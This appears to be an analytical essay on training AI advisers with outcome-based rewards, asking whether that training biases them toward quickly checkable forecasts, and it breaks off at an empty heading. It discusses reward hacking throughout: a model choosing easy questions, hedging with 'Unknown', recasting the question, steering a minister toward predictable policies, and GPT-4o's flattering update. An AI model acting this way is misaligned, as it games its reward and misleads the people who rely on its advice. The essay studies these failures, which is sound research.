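# Bias toward Quickly Checkable Questions in AI Advisers Trained on Outcomes

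## What outcome-scored training is and what it may leave out

Outcome-scored training trains an AI model with a reward that depends on what later happened in the world, not on whether a user liked the answer. Researchers have so far used it mostly to build forecasters, which are language models that read some news, state a probability for an event, and receive a reward once the outcome is known. A company could train advisers, systems that people consult before making a decision, in the same way. But advice is only partly forecasting. An adviser also compares options, guesses at the distant future, weighs one group's interests against another's, and takes a view on what the problem is. Events will never settle some of these questions, and will settle others only long after training has ended. Training on outcomes may therefore improve the part of advice that someone can check soon and leave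 the rest unchanged, or make it worse.

### The training loop

Companies first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to shape how it answers. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers collect the model's responses to a prompt, rate them, and update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. What the model learns depends heavily on where the ratings come from. In mathematics and programming, they can come from an automatic check, such as a known answer or a test that runs the code, which researchers call a verifiable reward. Outcome-scored training instead rates responses by how events turn out.

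*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop. The model gets a yes-or-no question about an event, along with news from before a cutoff date only. It reasons in writing and ends with a probability, and it does this four times for each question. A separate model, which can read the later news, then determines what happened. Forecasters say a question "resolves" when an agreed source settles its answer. Each of the four forecasts gets a score, and the update makes those that scored above average more likely. The questions in such datasets are often about minor events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) includes questions about whether Apple would launch an iPhone SE on February 19 and whether the football club Southampton would win on a given day.

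A common score is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the model's four forecasts are 90%, 70%, 60% and 40% and the event happens, the scores are 0.01, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.36, with an average of 0.155. Training then pushes the model toward the 90% and 70% answers, strongly away from the 40% answer, and only very slightly away from the 60% answer. A lucky guess may score well on a single event, but luck mostly averages out over thousands of questions. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that on any given question, a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability they believe.

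The reward depends only on the final probability. *Forecasting with RL*, a working recipe from the AI company Thinking Machines, ends its prompt with an instruction to output the probability alone. When the model reasons in writing first, as in *Future-as-Label*, the update acts on every word of the answer, so the reasoning changes along with the forecast even though nobody has graded it.

The loop also needs answers soon. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the rewards as "sparse and delayed." In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limited the delay to a day. Each evening their system collected questions due to resolve the next day, and 24 and a half hours later it searched for the answers. On average, it discarded 35.65% of the questions because it found no usable answer in time.

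Training on past events avoids the wait, but it brings a limit of its own. The events have to fall after the point where the model's reading stops, or the model may simply remember what happened. That caps the horizon, the time between a forecast and the resolution of its question, at roughly the age of the model's knowledge. In *Future-as-Label* horizons ran from days to several weeks. To train on ten-year questions, someone would need a model that had read nothing from the past ten years. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* does suggest building models with strict historical cutoffs, as a way to test forecasting methods. (Forethought is a research organization, and "epistemics" here means helping people work out what is true.)

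### Why reward outcomes instead of approval

Developers have long trained assistants on human approval instead of outcomes. People pick the better of two answers or press a thumbs-up button, and training makes the favored kind of answer more common. A known defect of this method is that it can reward flattery, because people like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive acts. The company began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, though OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes that together weakened the reward that had been limiting flattery. Companies also have a commercial reason to leave some flattery in. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions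 and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants had more trust in the flattering model's competence and morality.

Ordinary approval data rewards flattery weakly overall, but considerably in some cases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded three sets of human choices between answers. The chosen answer was more often the more agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of this preference appeared where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, as they might to an adviser, the margin reached 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between models, but was slightly negative in a dataset with annotators from five countries.

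*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a remedy on a shopping assistant. One version was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, and the other on ratings given once the outcome of the purchase was known. During training, language models played the customers and simulated the outcomes. 200 people then tested the two versions. They rated the version trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 right after the conversation, but 2.65 after learning whether the product met their needs. The version trained on later ratings scored 3.69 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers kept or returned the item, was 64% with the first version and 23% with the second.

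That is a large difference, and it was found with real users. But the reward was still a rating, though a better-informed one, so the method resembles outcome-scored training but is not quite an instance of it. Shopping advice is also close to the easiest kind. The buyer can learn at once whether a television has 8K resolution, and that is most of what the buyer wanted to know. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* proposes using AI to write and resolve forecasting questions in bulk, and separately proposes showing what AI advice can do to governments, which ask harder questions than shoppers.

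### A minister asks about a rent freeze

Suppose a rent freeze is about to lapse, and a minister asks an AI adviser whether to extend it for two years. A useful reply has at least five parts. The figures below are invented.

| Part of the advice | What the adviser might tell her | Does it resolve? |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term forecast | With an extension, advertised rents on flats outside the freeze will rise by more than 4% in six months | Yes, in six months, provided she extends the freeze |
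| Comparison with and without the freeze | An extension will keep 30,000 more tenants in their homes than a lapse would | Never directly, because only one of the two will happen |
| Effect on housing supply | In ten years the country will have 5% fewer rental flats than it would have had | The count of flats resolves in ten years; the freeze's share in it never does directly |
| Weighing of interests | The gain to sitting tenants justifies the cost to owners and future renters | Never |
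| Framing | Rent is the wrong target; the trouble is how few homes builders can put up near jobs | Never |

Even the near-term forecast takes a long time to check compared with the pace of the training loop. A developer in a hurry would rather ask whether parliament will pass the extension by the end of the month.

The comparison doesn't resolve because only the chosen option's outcome is observed, as in the shopping study, where only participants who bought something learned whether it suited them. Economists can later estimate the other outcome by comparing places with and without rent control. Canada's housing agency, CMHC, reviewed 49 such studies and found that controlled rents grow more slowly, uncontrolled rents grow faster and the rental stock tends to shrink, while the effect on new construction is unclear. The economist Konstantin Kholodilin's review is more negative. Smart Cities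 Dive reports that 11 of the 16 studies he covered on new construction, and 12 of 16 on total supply, found a negative effect. A developer could reward a model for agreeing with this literature, but the reward would then be based on agreement with experts, who don't entirely agree with each other, rather than on an event.

DIW Berlin's *Rent control effects through the lens of empirical research* lists 16 effects that researchers have studied, including housing quality, homelessness, commute times and marriage. An excellent forecast of next spring's rents covers only one or two of them. Even a minister who knew all 16 would still have to decide how to weigh a sitting tenant's security against a newcomer's difficulty finding a flat in 2036. Forethought makes a similar distinction about AI advice in general. Forecasting accuracy is fairly easy to check against the truth, but it's much harder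 to check whether a conceptual clarification clarifies anything or merely satisfies the reader. Very long-run forecasts are also hard to check, because the truth is well defined but can't yet be observed.

In a recent case from New York, *Mayor Mamdani's Statement on the Rent Guidelines Board's Final Vote* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) announced on June 25 that the board had frozen rents on one- and two-year leases for the city's rent-stabilized apartments. A day later, Gupta (2026), a member of the board, responded in *After the Mamdani Rent Freeze* that the vote settles what happens to rents in October but leaves open whether those roughly one million apartments will still be standing, habitable and occupied in 2046.

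Traders had been betting on the freeze in prediction markets, which are a common source of training questions. The rules on Struct's *Will Mamdani freeze NYC rents before 2027* require a 0.0% increase for both lease lengths, in effect by the end of 2026. The rules on Solflare's *Will Mamdani freeze the rent in 2026?* require only a final vote on either lease length, and a rent cut also counts. A freeze on one-year leases alone would have made the answer No on Struct and Yes on Solflare. Both questions were carefully written to be checkable, but they cover only whether the freeze will happen, not whether it should.

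### The streetlight effect and four separate claims

This hazard is generally called the streetlight effect, which means searching where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a joke in which a policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight. After a few minutes, the policeman asks whether the man is sure he lost them here. The man says no, he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. The joke dates from the 1920s or earlier. In a Persian version, the folk character Nasreddin loses a ring in a dark room and searches for it in the bright yard. By 1964, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan was applying the idea to social science as "the principle of the drunkard's search."

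Freedman (2010), in *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong*, describes how doctors in the 1980s gave heart-attack patients drugs that steadied the heartbeat, which is easy to measure. Cardiologists did not realize until the early 1990s that the drugs were killing people. Economists have since produced a similar effect in the laboratory. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* reports that participants who learned the value of one attractive project made fewer breakthrough discoveries.

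Said of AI advisers, "streetlight effect" can mean four different things, and people tend to slide from one to another.

Selection is the claim that checkable questions make up a much larger share of the training data than of the questions people need help with. Anyone with access to the question sets can test this by counting. Counting won't show what the model learned, though, because training on questions about football results and rent indices might also improve its reasoning about housing policy.

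The neglect claim is that outcome-scored training improves the scored part of a model's advice while the unscored part, meaning whatever has no effect on the reward, stays the same or gets worse. Testing this requires grading both parts of the same model's advice before and after training, and the unscored part is hard to grade. If researchers had an agreed way to grade how a model weighs tenants' interests against owners', developers could have put it into the reward. It also matters whether the unscored part stays the same or gets worse. An adviser whose judgment stays the same does the minister no new harm, unless she takes its accurate forecasts as a sign that its judgment is good too.

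Hedging means that the unscored part of an answer becomes vague. The minister, for example, gets a precise rent forecast followed by a paragraph about how reasonable people differ. To show that this happens, researchers have to measure how far answers commit themselves and decide how much commitment the question called for, since an AI system may be right to leave the weighing of interests to an elected minister. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that a model trained on the Brier score alone answered "Unknown" in about 40% of samples, against about 4% when correct answers earned an extra reward. This is evidence that a badly chosen score can teach evasion, but the questions were all scored, so the result has no direct bearing on what happens to the parts of an answer that nobody scores.

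Recasting means answering a checkable question instead of the one the user asked, when that question matters less to the decision. The minister asks whether she should extend the freeze, and the adviser replies that parliament will probably extend it. Solflare's page at one point showed a 76% chance of a New York freeze. An undecided board member could have learned from that number what traders expected the board to do, but nothing about what it should do. To detect recasting, a researcher has to compare the question asked with the question answered. Tests for the other failures can miss it because a recast answer is specific enough to pass a check for vagueness and may well be accurate.

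Evidence for one of these claims therefore provides little support for the other three. Finding vague or recast answers in a released model also doesn't show that outcome-scored training caused them, since companies also train chatbots to hold back on politics.

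## What incentive theory and learning theory predict

Economists have studied a version of the neglect problem in teacher pay. Around 1990, Americans were arguing over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the tests. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model in which either side can be right, depending on how teaching the tested skills interacts with teaching the untested ones.

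AI researchers have since borrowed this way of thinking. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designer of a reward function to someone drafting a contract who can't write down everything they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Holmstrom and Milgrom's work as a model of what goes wrong when an agent optimizes measurable stand-ins for a goal. The analogy is useful, but a language model isn't an employee, so the comparison needs some care.

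### One measured task and one unmeasured task

A stripped-down version of the model fits in a few lines. A worker puts effort t₁ into a task that her employer can measure and effort t₂ into one that he can't. For an adviser, these might be near-term forecasting and the weighing of interests. The employer pays w per unit of t₁ and nothing for t₂. She does some of the unmeasured work anyway, because she enjoys it or thinks it matters, and b stands for the strength of that motive. Effort costs her

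½(t₁² + t₂²) + k·t₁·t₂

where k lies between −1 and 1. If k is positive, work on one task makes work on the other more costly, so the tasks compete. If k is negative, they reinforce each other.

The worker maximizes w·t₁ + b·t₂ minus this cost. She adds effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it brings in, which gives w = t₁ + k·t₂ and b = t₂ + k·t₁. Solving the pair for the unmeasured task gives

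t₂ = (b − kw)/(1 − k²)

as long as both efforts are positive. With b = 1, the unmeasured effort comes out as follows.

| Reward w on the measured task | Tasks compete (k = 0.5) | No interaction (k = 0) | Tasks reinforce (k = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.67 |

The employer pays only for measured work. The sign of k determines whether measured and unmeasured work compete or reinforce each other. Doubling the reward eliminates the unmeasured work if they compete and increases it by a third if they reinforce each other.

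Whether tasks compete or reinforce each other also affects how much the employer should pay for measured work. Suppose a unit of measured work is worth 2 to him, a unit of unmeasured work is worth 1, and he measures without error. The best rate of pay is then 2 − k, which is 1.5 when the tasks compete (k = 0.5) and 2.5 when they reinforce each other (k = −0.5). Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyze a more extreme case, in which a builder cares only about his total effort, not how he divides it. A homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those, the best contract pays a flat fee, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all his effort away from them.

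All this assumes that the worker has some motive of her own. If b is zero and the tasks compete, she never does the unmeasured work, so a reward for the other task cannot crowd it out.

### What effort means for a language model

A model doesn't get tired, but its tasks could still compete for space in an answer. If a developer caps answers at 300 words, a sentence about housing supply in 2036 takes the place of one about next spring's rents. The reasoning budget, which limits how much a model may write to itself before answering, creates the same tradeoff. But a developer can raise either limit, and tasks hardly compete for reasoning once more of it barely improves the forecast.

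The effect of shared weights is harder to predict. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and the same ones produce both the rent forecast and the passage on fairness to tenants, so an update that improves one will usually change the other. Practice at weighing conflicting evidence might help with both, but practice at getting quickly to a number might make the model worse at judging whether rent is the right target. So k could have either sign, and only training experiments can determine which.

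In theory, training need not degrade the parts of an answer that earn no reward, though people often infer that it must. Suppose an answer contains a forecast and a paragraph about values, and only the forecast earns a reward. The paragraph varies from one attempt to the next. If its quality is unrelated to the forecast's score in the same attempt, good paragraphs accompany above-average forecasts about as often as bad ones do. Over many questions, the effects of training on the paragraph then roughly cancel, leaving some random drift. The paragraph gets systematically worse only if worse paragraphs tend to accompany better forecasts, for instance because the two share a word limit. If careful framing tends to accompany better forecasts, training improves the framing even without a reward for it.

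The motive b has no exact counterpart in an AI model, and this difference has the opposite effect. A conscientious teacher's motive persists from day to day, but a model's judgment comes from earlier training on human writing and human approval, and outcome-scored training doesn't renew it. Developers can penalize straying from the starting model or mix in other rewards. Without either, the model could drift further from that judgment over a long training run.

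Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive an organizational remedy, which is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. This is awkward in schools but looks fairly easy for AI, since a developer could train a forecaster on outcomes and let a separately trained adviser consult it. Further training of one model would not change the other's weights, but the developer would still have to find a way to train the adviser.

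### Which question the model answers

Recasting has a different source, in the arithmetic of the score. If an event has true probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can make the last term zero by stating q = p, which is why the rule is proper. The term p(1 − p) depends only on the question, so it remains however honest or skilled the forecaster is. It is 0.24 for an event with a 60% chance and 0.0475 for one with a 95% chance.

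Suppose a developer trains a model on full advice, using a checker that finds and scores any predictions the advice contains. In answering the minister, the model could forecast whether advertised rents will rise by more than 4%, which has a true chance of 60%, or whether parliament will vote before the summer recess, which has a true chance of 95%. Lower scores are better. If the model correctly gives the rent rise a 60% chance, its expected score is 0.24. If it wrongly gives the vote an 85% chance, its expected score is only 0.0575. So although a proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts on a given question, the model can still improve its score by choosing questions that are easier to predict.

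This argument fails when someone else sets the questions. In *Future-as-Label*, the model makes four forecasts of the same event during training, so an easy question gives none of them an advantage. *FutureWorld* also gave its forecasters their questions. The incentive would appear if the model chose what to predict in each attempt, as it does when giving open-ended advice. Attempts containing only safe predictions would then score above the group average, and training would make such attempts more common.

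A developer could instead reward improvement over a baseline, such as a betting market's price m. For a forecaster who states the true probability p, the expected improvement is (m − p)². A forecast of 95% gets no reward if traders already price the event at 95%. This seems clearly better, but it still doesn't reward relevance. It rewards the model for finding questions the market has got wrong, and those may well be obscure ones that few traders bother with, rather than ones a minister needs answered.

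### How far ahead training can look

A training question can't span more time than the age of the model's knowledge when training begins, and long questions are scarce even within that limit. If the knowledge is twelve months old, a one-month question can start at any time in the first eleven months after its cutoff, while an eleven-month question has to start in the first month. If suitable questions of every length came up at the same steady rate, the training set would contain eleven times as many one-month questions as eleven-month ones.

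*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that training a model on events it has already read about doesn't exercise its search or reasoning. Using an older model widens the window of events it hasn't read about, but older models have weaker abilities and stale background knowledge. Lee, Yang and colleagues also point out that a short window reflects the conditions of its time, so a model trained to predict economic indicators during a boom may do badly in a downturn.

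The cap applies only if the label has to be the outcome itself. Lee and colleagues suggest avoiding it by grading an early forecast against a later forecast of the same event, taken from a market or from the model itself. For example, training could grade a January forecast of the rental stock in 2036 against one made in December, after a year of data on building permits. They would extend this to vague questions, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English education.

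I think the idea has promise, but it works only if the later forecast is better. It also can't correct a mistake that both forecasts share. If neither accounts for landlords turning flats into holiday lets, training will reinforce the omission.

The cap would also matter less if skill at short horizons carried over to long ones. This seems likely for some parts of the task, such as starting from how often similar things have happened before, but less likely for predicting effects that take years to show, such as landlords gradually giving up on repairs.

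### Outcomes that never arrive

Waiting longer doesn't help with the comparison the minister most wants, between extending the freeze and letting it lapse. A conditional question such as "If the freeze lapses, will rents rise by more than 4%?" can be resolved only if the freeze lapses. If she extends it, the developer has to discard the question.

Training on past decisions leaves a subtler problem, because a model can be rewarded for correctly predicting what follows a decision even if the decision didn't cause it. Suppose cities tend to freeze rents when rents are already climbing, and a freeze has no effect on the rents it doesn't cover. Those uncovered rents might then rise quickly in 60% of the cities with a freeze and 40% of the cities without one. A model trained on the Brier score learns to answer 60% and 40%, which are exactly right as conditional forecasts. But a minister who reads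 them as the effect of a freeze will wrongly conclude that it raises the chance of fast rent growth by 20 percentage points.

If the adviser can influence the decision, the problem of question choice returns even when the questions are fixed and the forecasts are honest. Suppose rents have a 95% chance of staying below a threshold under an extension and a 60% chance after a lapse. Only the forecast for the chosen option is scored. If she follows the adviser's recommendation, its expected score is 0.0475 for recommending the extension and 0.24 for recommending the lapse, where lower is better. Its reward therefore favors the more predictable policy, whatever the policy's merits.

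One mathematical fix is for the minister to choose at random, with a known probability for each option, and for the developer to divide each score by the probability of the option she chose. If an option with a one-in-ten chance were chosen, its score would be multiplied by ten. On average, the adviser would then gain nothing by steering her. I don't expect ministers to decide policies such as rent freezes at random.

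The argument is much weaker where similar decisions recur and the options are assigned at random, as in a medical trial or a lottery for housing vouchers. The average difference between the options can then serve as a training label, even though nobody sees both outcomes for any one person. Lee and colleagues propose training on "counterfactual events" to stop models from relying on memory, but this doesn't provide a real outcome for the policy a government rejected.

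### Goodhart's law and the attributes a proxy omits

A developer who trains an adviser on forecasts is using accuracy as a proxy for good advice. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

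- **Regressional.** Selecting for a high score also selects for luck. Thousands of training questions shrink this problem.
- **Extremal.** A correlation found in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. Accurate human forecasters may also tend to have good judgment, but a model trained on a vast number of forecasts is nothing like the people in whom anyone would have observed that.
- **Causal.** Acting on the measure changes its relationship to the goal, as when an adviser steers a minister toward whatever is easiest to predict.
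- **Adversarial.** Someone with other goals games the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave her geography classes the answers to a state test.

The extremal version seems most relevant to outcome-scored training because it requires neither bad luck nor an adviser who can influence events.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, tried to prove when leaving attributes out of a machine's objective does harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, a machine optimizes a proxy that includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above that minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

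Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the system optimized only revenue and engagement, total value rose for a while, leveled off and then fell. Optimizing any other pair of attributes also eventually led to a loss. They also prove that, if the trade-offs meet a further condition and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimization eventually pushes total value below any given level.

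In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the result about omitted attributes but disputes the further condition. He argues that it is too weak to show that harm occurs, because a lower limit on an omitted attribute may keep its loss from outweighing the gain elsewhere. In his example, happiness and beauty count equally, and a machine that maximizes only happiness always ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0. This is a loss overall if both started at 3, but a small gain if both started at 2. He argues that the condition is also too strong, since it excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get.

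Neth's replacement is easier to apply. Optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now if some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every feasible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. A minister might well think this true of advice, since an adviser with superb forecasts and no sense of what matters could be worse than the one she has.

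Neth's result, like the one it builds on, concerns the long run, but real training runs stop. The more serious gap for the present question is the assumption that every attribute uses up a scarce resource. This assumption makes tasks compete, which Holmstrom and Milgrom left open. If good framing takes an adviser a few sentences and improves its forecasts, the proof does not apply.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that holding the omitted attributes constant removes the problem, and that regularly revising the proxy can also help. Neth objects that both remedies require measuring attributes that people left out because they couldn't measure them. He makes the more modest suggestion to keep optimizing until things seem to be getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. For an adviser, people would compare its advice on hard questions before and after each round of training. They would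 need to tell which advice was better, but not by how much.

Rewarding good advice directly and adding a small bonus for accuracy, as a means to good advice, might not avoid these problems. The main example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) is an agent that can stay at a useful intermediate point or go on to the final goal, where it gets a large reward but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the reward function gives even a small reward for the intermediate point, staying there yields more on average, so the agent never goes on. This requires that the agent can collect the small reward repeatedly. An adviser that answers one question and stops can't do that, but one that issues weekly rent forecasts while working on a minister's housing brief for a year perhaps could.

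### Easily measured goals and the verifier's law

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a broader version of this worry. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can find a persuasive message by trial and error, but that method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her, because no quick result shows whether he decided well. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these two kinds of task, since it can search through enormous numbers of strategies for anything measurable. One of his examples is legislation that comes to be optimized for seeming to address real problems.

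People usually notice when a tool is solving the wrong problem, but they may miss an adviser's bias toward quickly checkable questions. When the mathematician George Dantzig used his new optimization method to plan his own diet, the result included 500 gallons of vinegar. He ruled out vinegar, the next plan called for 200 bouillon cubes a day, and he eventually went back to common sense. Dantzig could see the absurdity at a glance, but a minister who receives an accurate forecast probably won't notice that its discussion of future renters is slightly thinner than it should be.

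Another objection is that a model that neglects values could still be better than the minister's human advisers, who have blind spots too. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) offered predictive policing as an example of a measurable goal displacing fairness. In a comment, the AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether people would, on reflection, prefer higher crime and higher costs with only human bias. Clarke largely conceded the point but added that adopting such a system now could entrench it. The gap between forecasting and judgment could also widen while both improve. Christiano's argument gives more reason to expect judgment to lag behind forecasting than to get worse.

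The AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) proposes a "law" that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is easiest to verify when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. A new diet is hard to verify, since anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli but it would take years to find out whether that is healthy. Preparation can make a task easier to check, as an answer key does for a mathematics contest. Training on past events helps in the same way, because the rent figures can be looked up immediately instead of after six months. The result is still noisy, because a good forecast of 60% will look wrong four times in ten. There is also no answer key for how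 to weigh interests.

As evidence, Wei observes that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He also remarks that a hard-to-verify benchmark would have trouble becoming popular, which weakens the evidence considerably. If researchers mostly build tests for what they can check, benchmark results will show rapid progress on checkable tasks whether or not models are improving at the others. A model could get better or worse at weighing tenants' interests against owners' without any change in its scores on popular benchmarks.

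## What happened when people were scored on checkable results

Theory leaves open whether rewarding measured work harms unmeasured work. England's health service provided something close to a test in 2001, when the government began publishing annual star ratings for hospitals, ambulance services and other health organizations. Each rating summarized performance on about 50 kinds of targets, including a few key ones. Managers of badly rated organizations risked public shaming and dismissal. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran similar tax-funded services without this combination of published ratings and sanctions, so Bevan and Hood treated them as a natural comparison group in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

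### Hospital targets in England

The measured results improved a great deal. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, England reported that almost none of the patients waiting for planned hospital treatment had waited over a year, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Since 1996, ambulance services had had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The target evidently had little effect on its own, as some services managed only 40% in 1999–2000. Once it counted toward star ratings, even the worst service got close to 70% within a year.

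Some of the reported improvement was not real. In a third of ambulance services, inspectors found signs that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours of admitting them to the department. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waiting times. In surveys, 77% of patients said they had spent under four hours in an emergency department in 2004–05, compared with 96% in the official figures. But the survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so patients also reported some improvement. Nicholas Timmins, whom LSE quotes in an account of Bevan's research, later wrote that there was "no doubt" the approach had worked on waiting times.

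In the clearest case of neglect, a major hospital's eye clinic met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. According to incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and that is probably an undercount. New and returning patients presumably competed for the same clinic hours, and the multitask model predicts harm in that situation.

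Bevan and Hood cite research that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the clinical quality of its adult critical care. Patients would therefore have been wrong to infer good critical care from a good rating, much as the minister might wrongly infer good judgment from good rent forecasts. The finding doesn't show that the ratings made critical care worse. Nobody systematically audited the data, so Bevan and Hood could not say how far losses elsewhere offset the shorter waits.

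A separate policy, competition between British hospitals, had a more alarming result. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) found that it shortened waiting times but substantially raised the death rate after emergency heart attacks, as Bridges and Woolcock recount in *Measuring What Matters*, a chapter in a World Bank handbook. Buyers of hospital care could see the waiting times but not those deaths. Propper and colleagues thought that hospitals under pressure on costs had probably cut services buyers couldn't observe, including some that kept heart-attack patients alive. They doubted that hospitals had set out to lower survival.

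In both cases the neglected outcome could be counted, and investigators eventually found the damage in the records. Nobody keeps a comparable record of how well an adviser weighs tenants' interests against owners', so similar neglect of that judgment could last much longer.

### Easily measured targets in Malawi and Nigeria

Bridges and Woolcock examined 20 years of projects to improve the management of public money in Malawi. Almost 70% of the projects' measures or targets concerned form, meaning whether institutions had the right laws, systems and structures. About 30% concerned function, such as whether the government spent what it had budgeted. The projects did considerably better on form than on function, and officials could claim success by pointing to the software they had installed and the people they had trained. In 2013 a scandal revealed that about $32 million of government money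 had been misappropriated in six months.

The problem is mostly in how the indicators were chosen. The World Bank and the government both had reasons to prefer indicators they could meet, and nobody had to game them afterwards.

In a program to save the lives of mothers and children, the World Bank paid Nigerian states for improvement on six health indicators. State officials told Bridges and Woolcock that frontline staff increasingly concentrated on easy gains, such as handing out vitamin supplements, instead of slower work, such as raising contraceptive use. Adding harder items to a score may therefore achieve little if people can earn the reward from the easy ones.

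Early measurement can also miss success. Bridges and Woolcock describe a hypothetical project to promote gender equality that might show no effect for years and then produce gradual, lasting change. A careful evaluation after five years would find no effect, and a government might cancel a good program as a result.

### What the forecasting tournaments scored

In the early 2010s IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a series of forecasting tournaments. A team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won them by wide margins. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the team's average Brier scores on more than 400 questions over four years were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with classified information. In *Edge Master Class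 2015*, Tetlock said that about an hour of training improved people's probability judgments by about 10% over the year. His best participants, the "superforecasters", could judge events 400 days away about as well as ordinary participants judged events 80 days away.

The choice of questions limits what this record can show. IARPA wanted rapid feedback on accuracy, so the questions had to resolve soon. It also wanted them to be neither hopeless nor obvious, so it chose events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance. One question was about casualties from naval clashes in the South China Sea. Policymakers care more about whether the eurozone is stable or what Vladimir Putin intends, but Tetlock concedes that tournaments can't include such questions. He describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance, and mentions critics who compare the tournaments to the drunk man who searches under the streetlight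 because the light is better there.

The best-known critic is Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events. As Tetlock and colleagues describe his argument, a 10% gain in accuracy about next year's global temperature is worth nothing if forecasters miss a one-in-10,000 chance of a sudden three-degree jump. Forecasting small naval clashes likewise seems trivial compared with preventing a war between the United States and China that could kill hundreds of millions.

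They reply that the program was never meant to estimate such risks. Dismissing it, they argue, is like dismissing a method that improves eyesight by 30% because people still can't see predators miles away. Small clashes may also give early warning of large ones. Governments can't prepare for every conceivable disaster, so they have to set priorities, and for that they need at least a rough judgment of probability.

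The reply makes a good case that short-run accuracy is useful, but not that the skill extends to rare or distant events. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested whether it does. To address this, Tetlock proposes grouping small questions into clusters that together bear on a large one.

The tournaments provide little evidence about neglect, because they scored participants' probabilities and not their views on what governments should do. They offer one example of recasting, in which some participants replaced a checkable question with a larger, more political one, the reverse of the feared pattern. The question was whether Swiss or French investigators would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some participants with strong views read this as asking whether Israel had killed him, and answered no. The best superforecasters noticed that polonium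 could have got there in several ways, and gave a higher probability. The investigators did find polonium. Scoring people on the original question discourages them from replacing it in this way.

### Forecasts that decision-makers do not use

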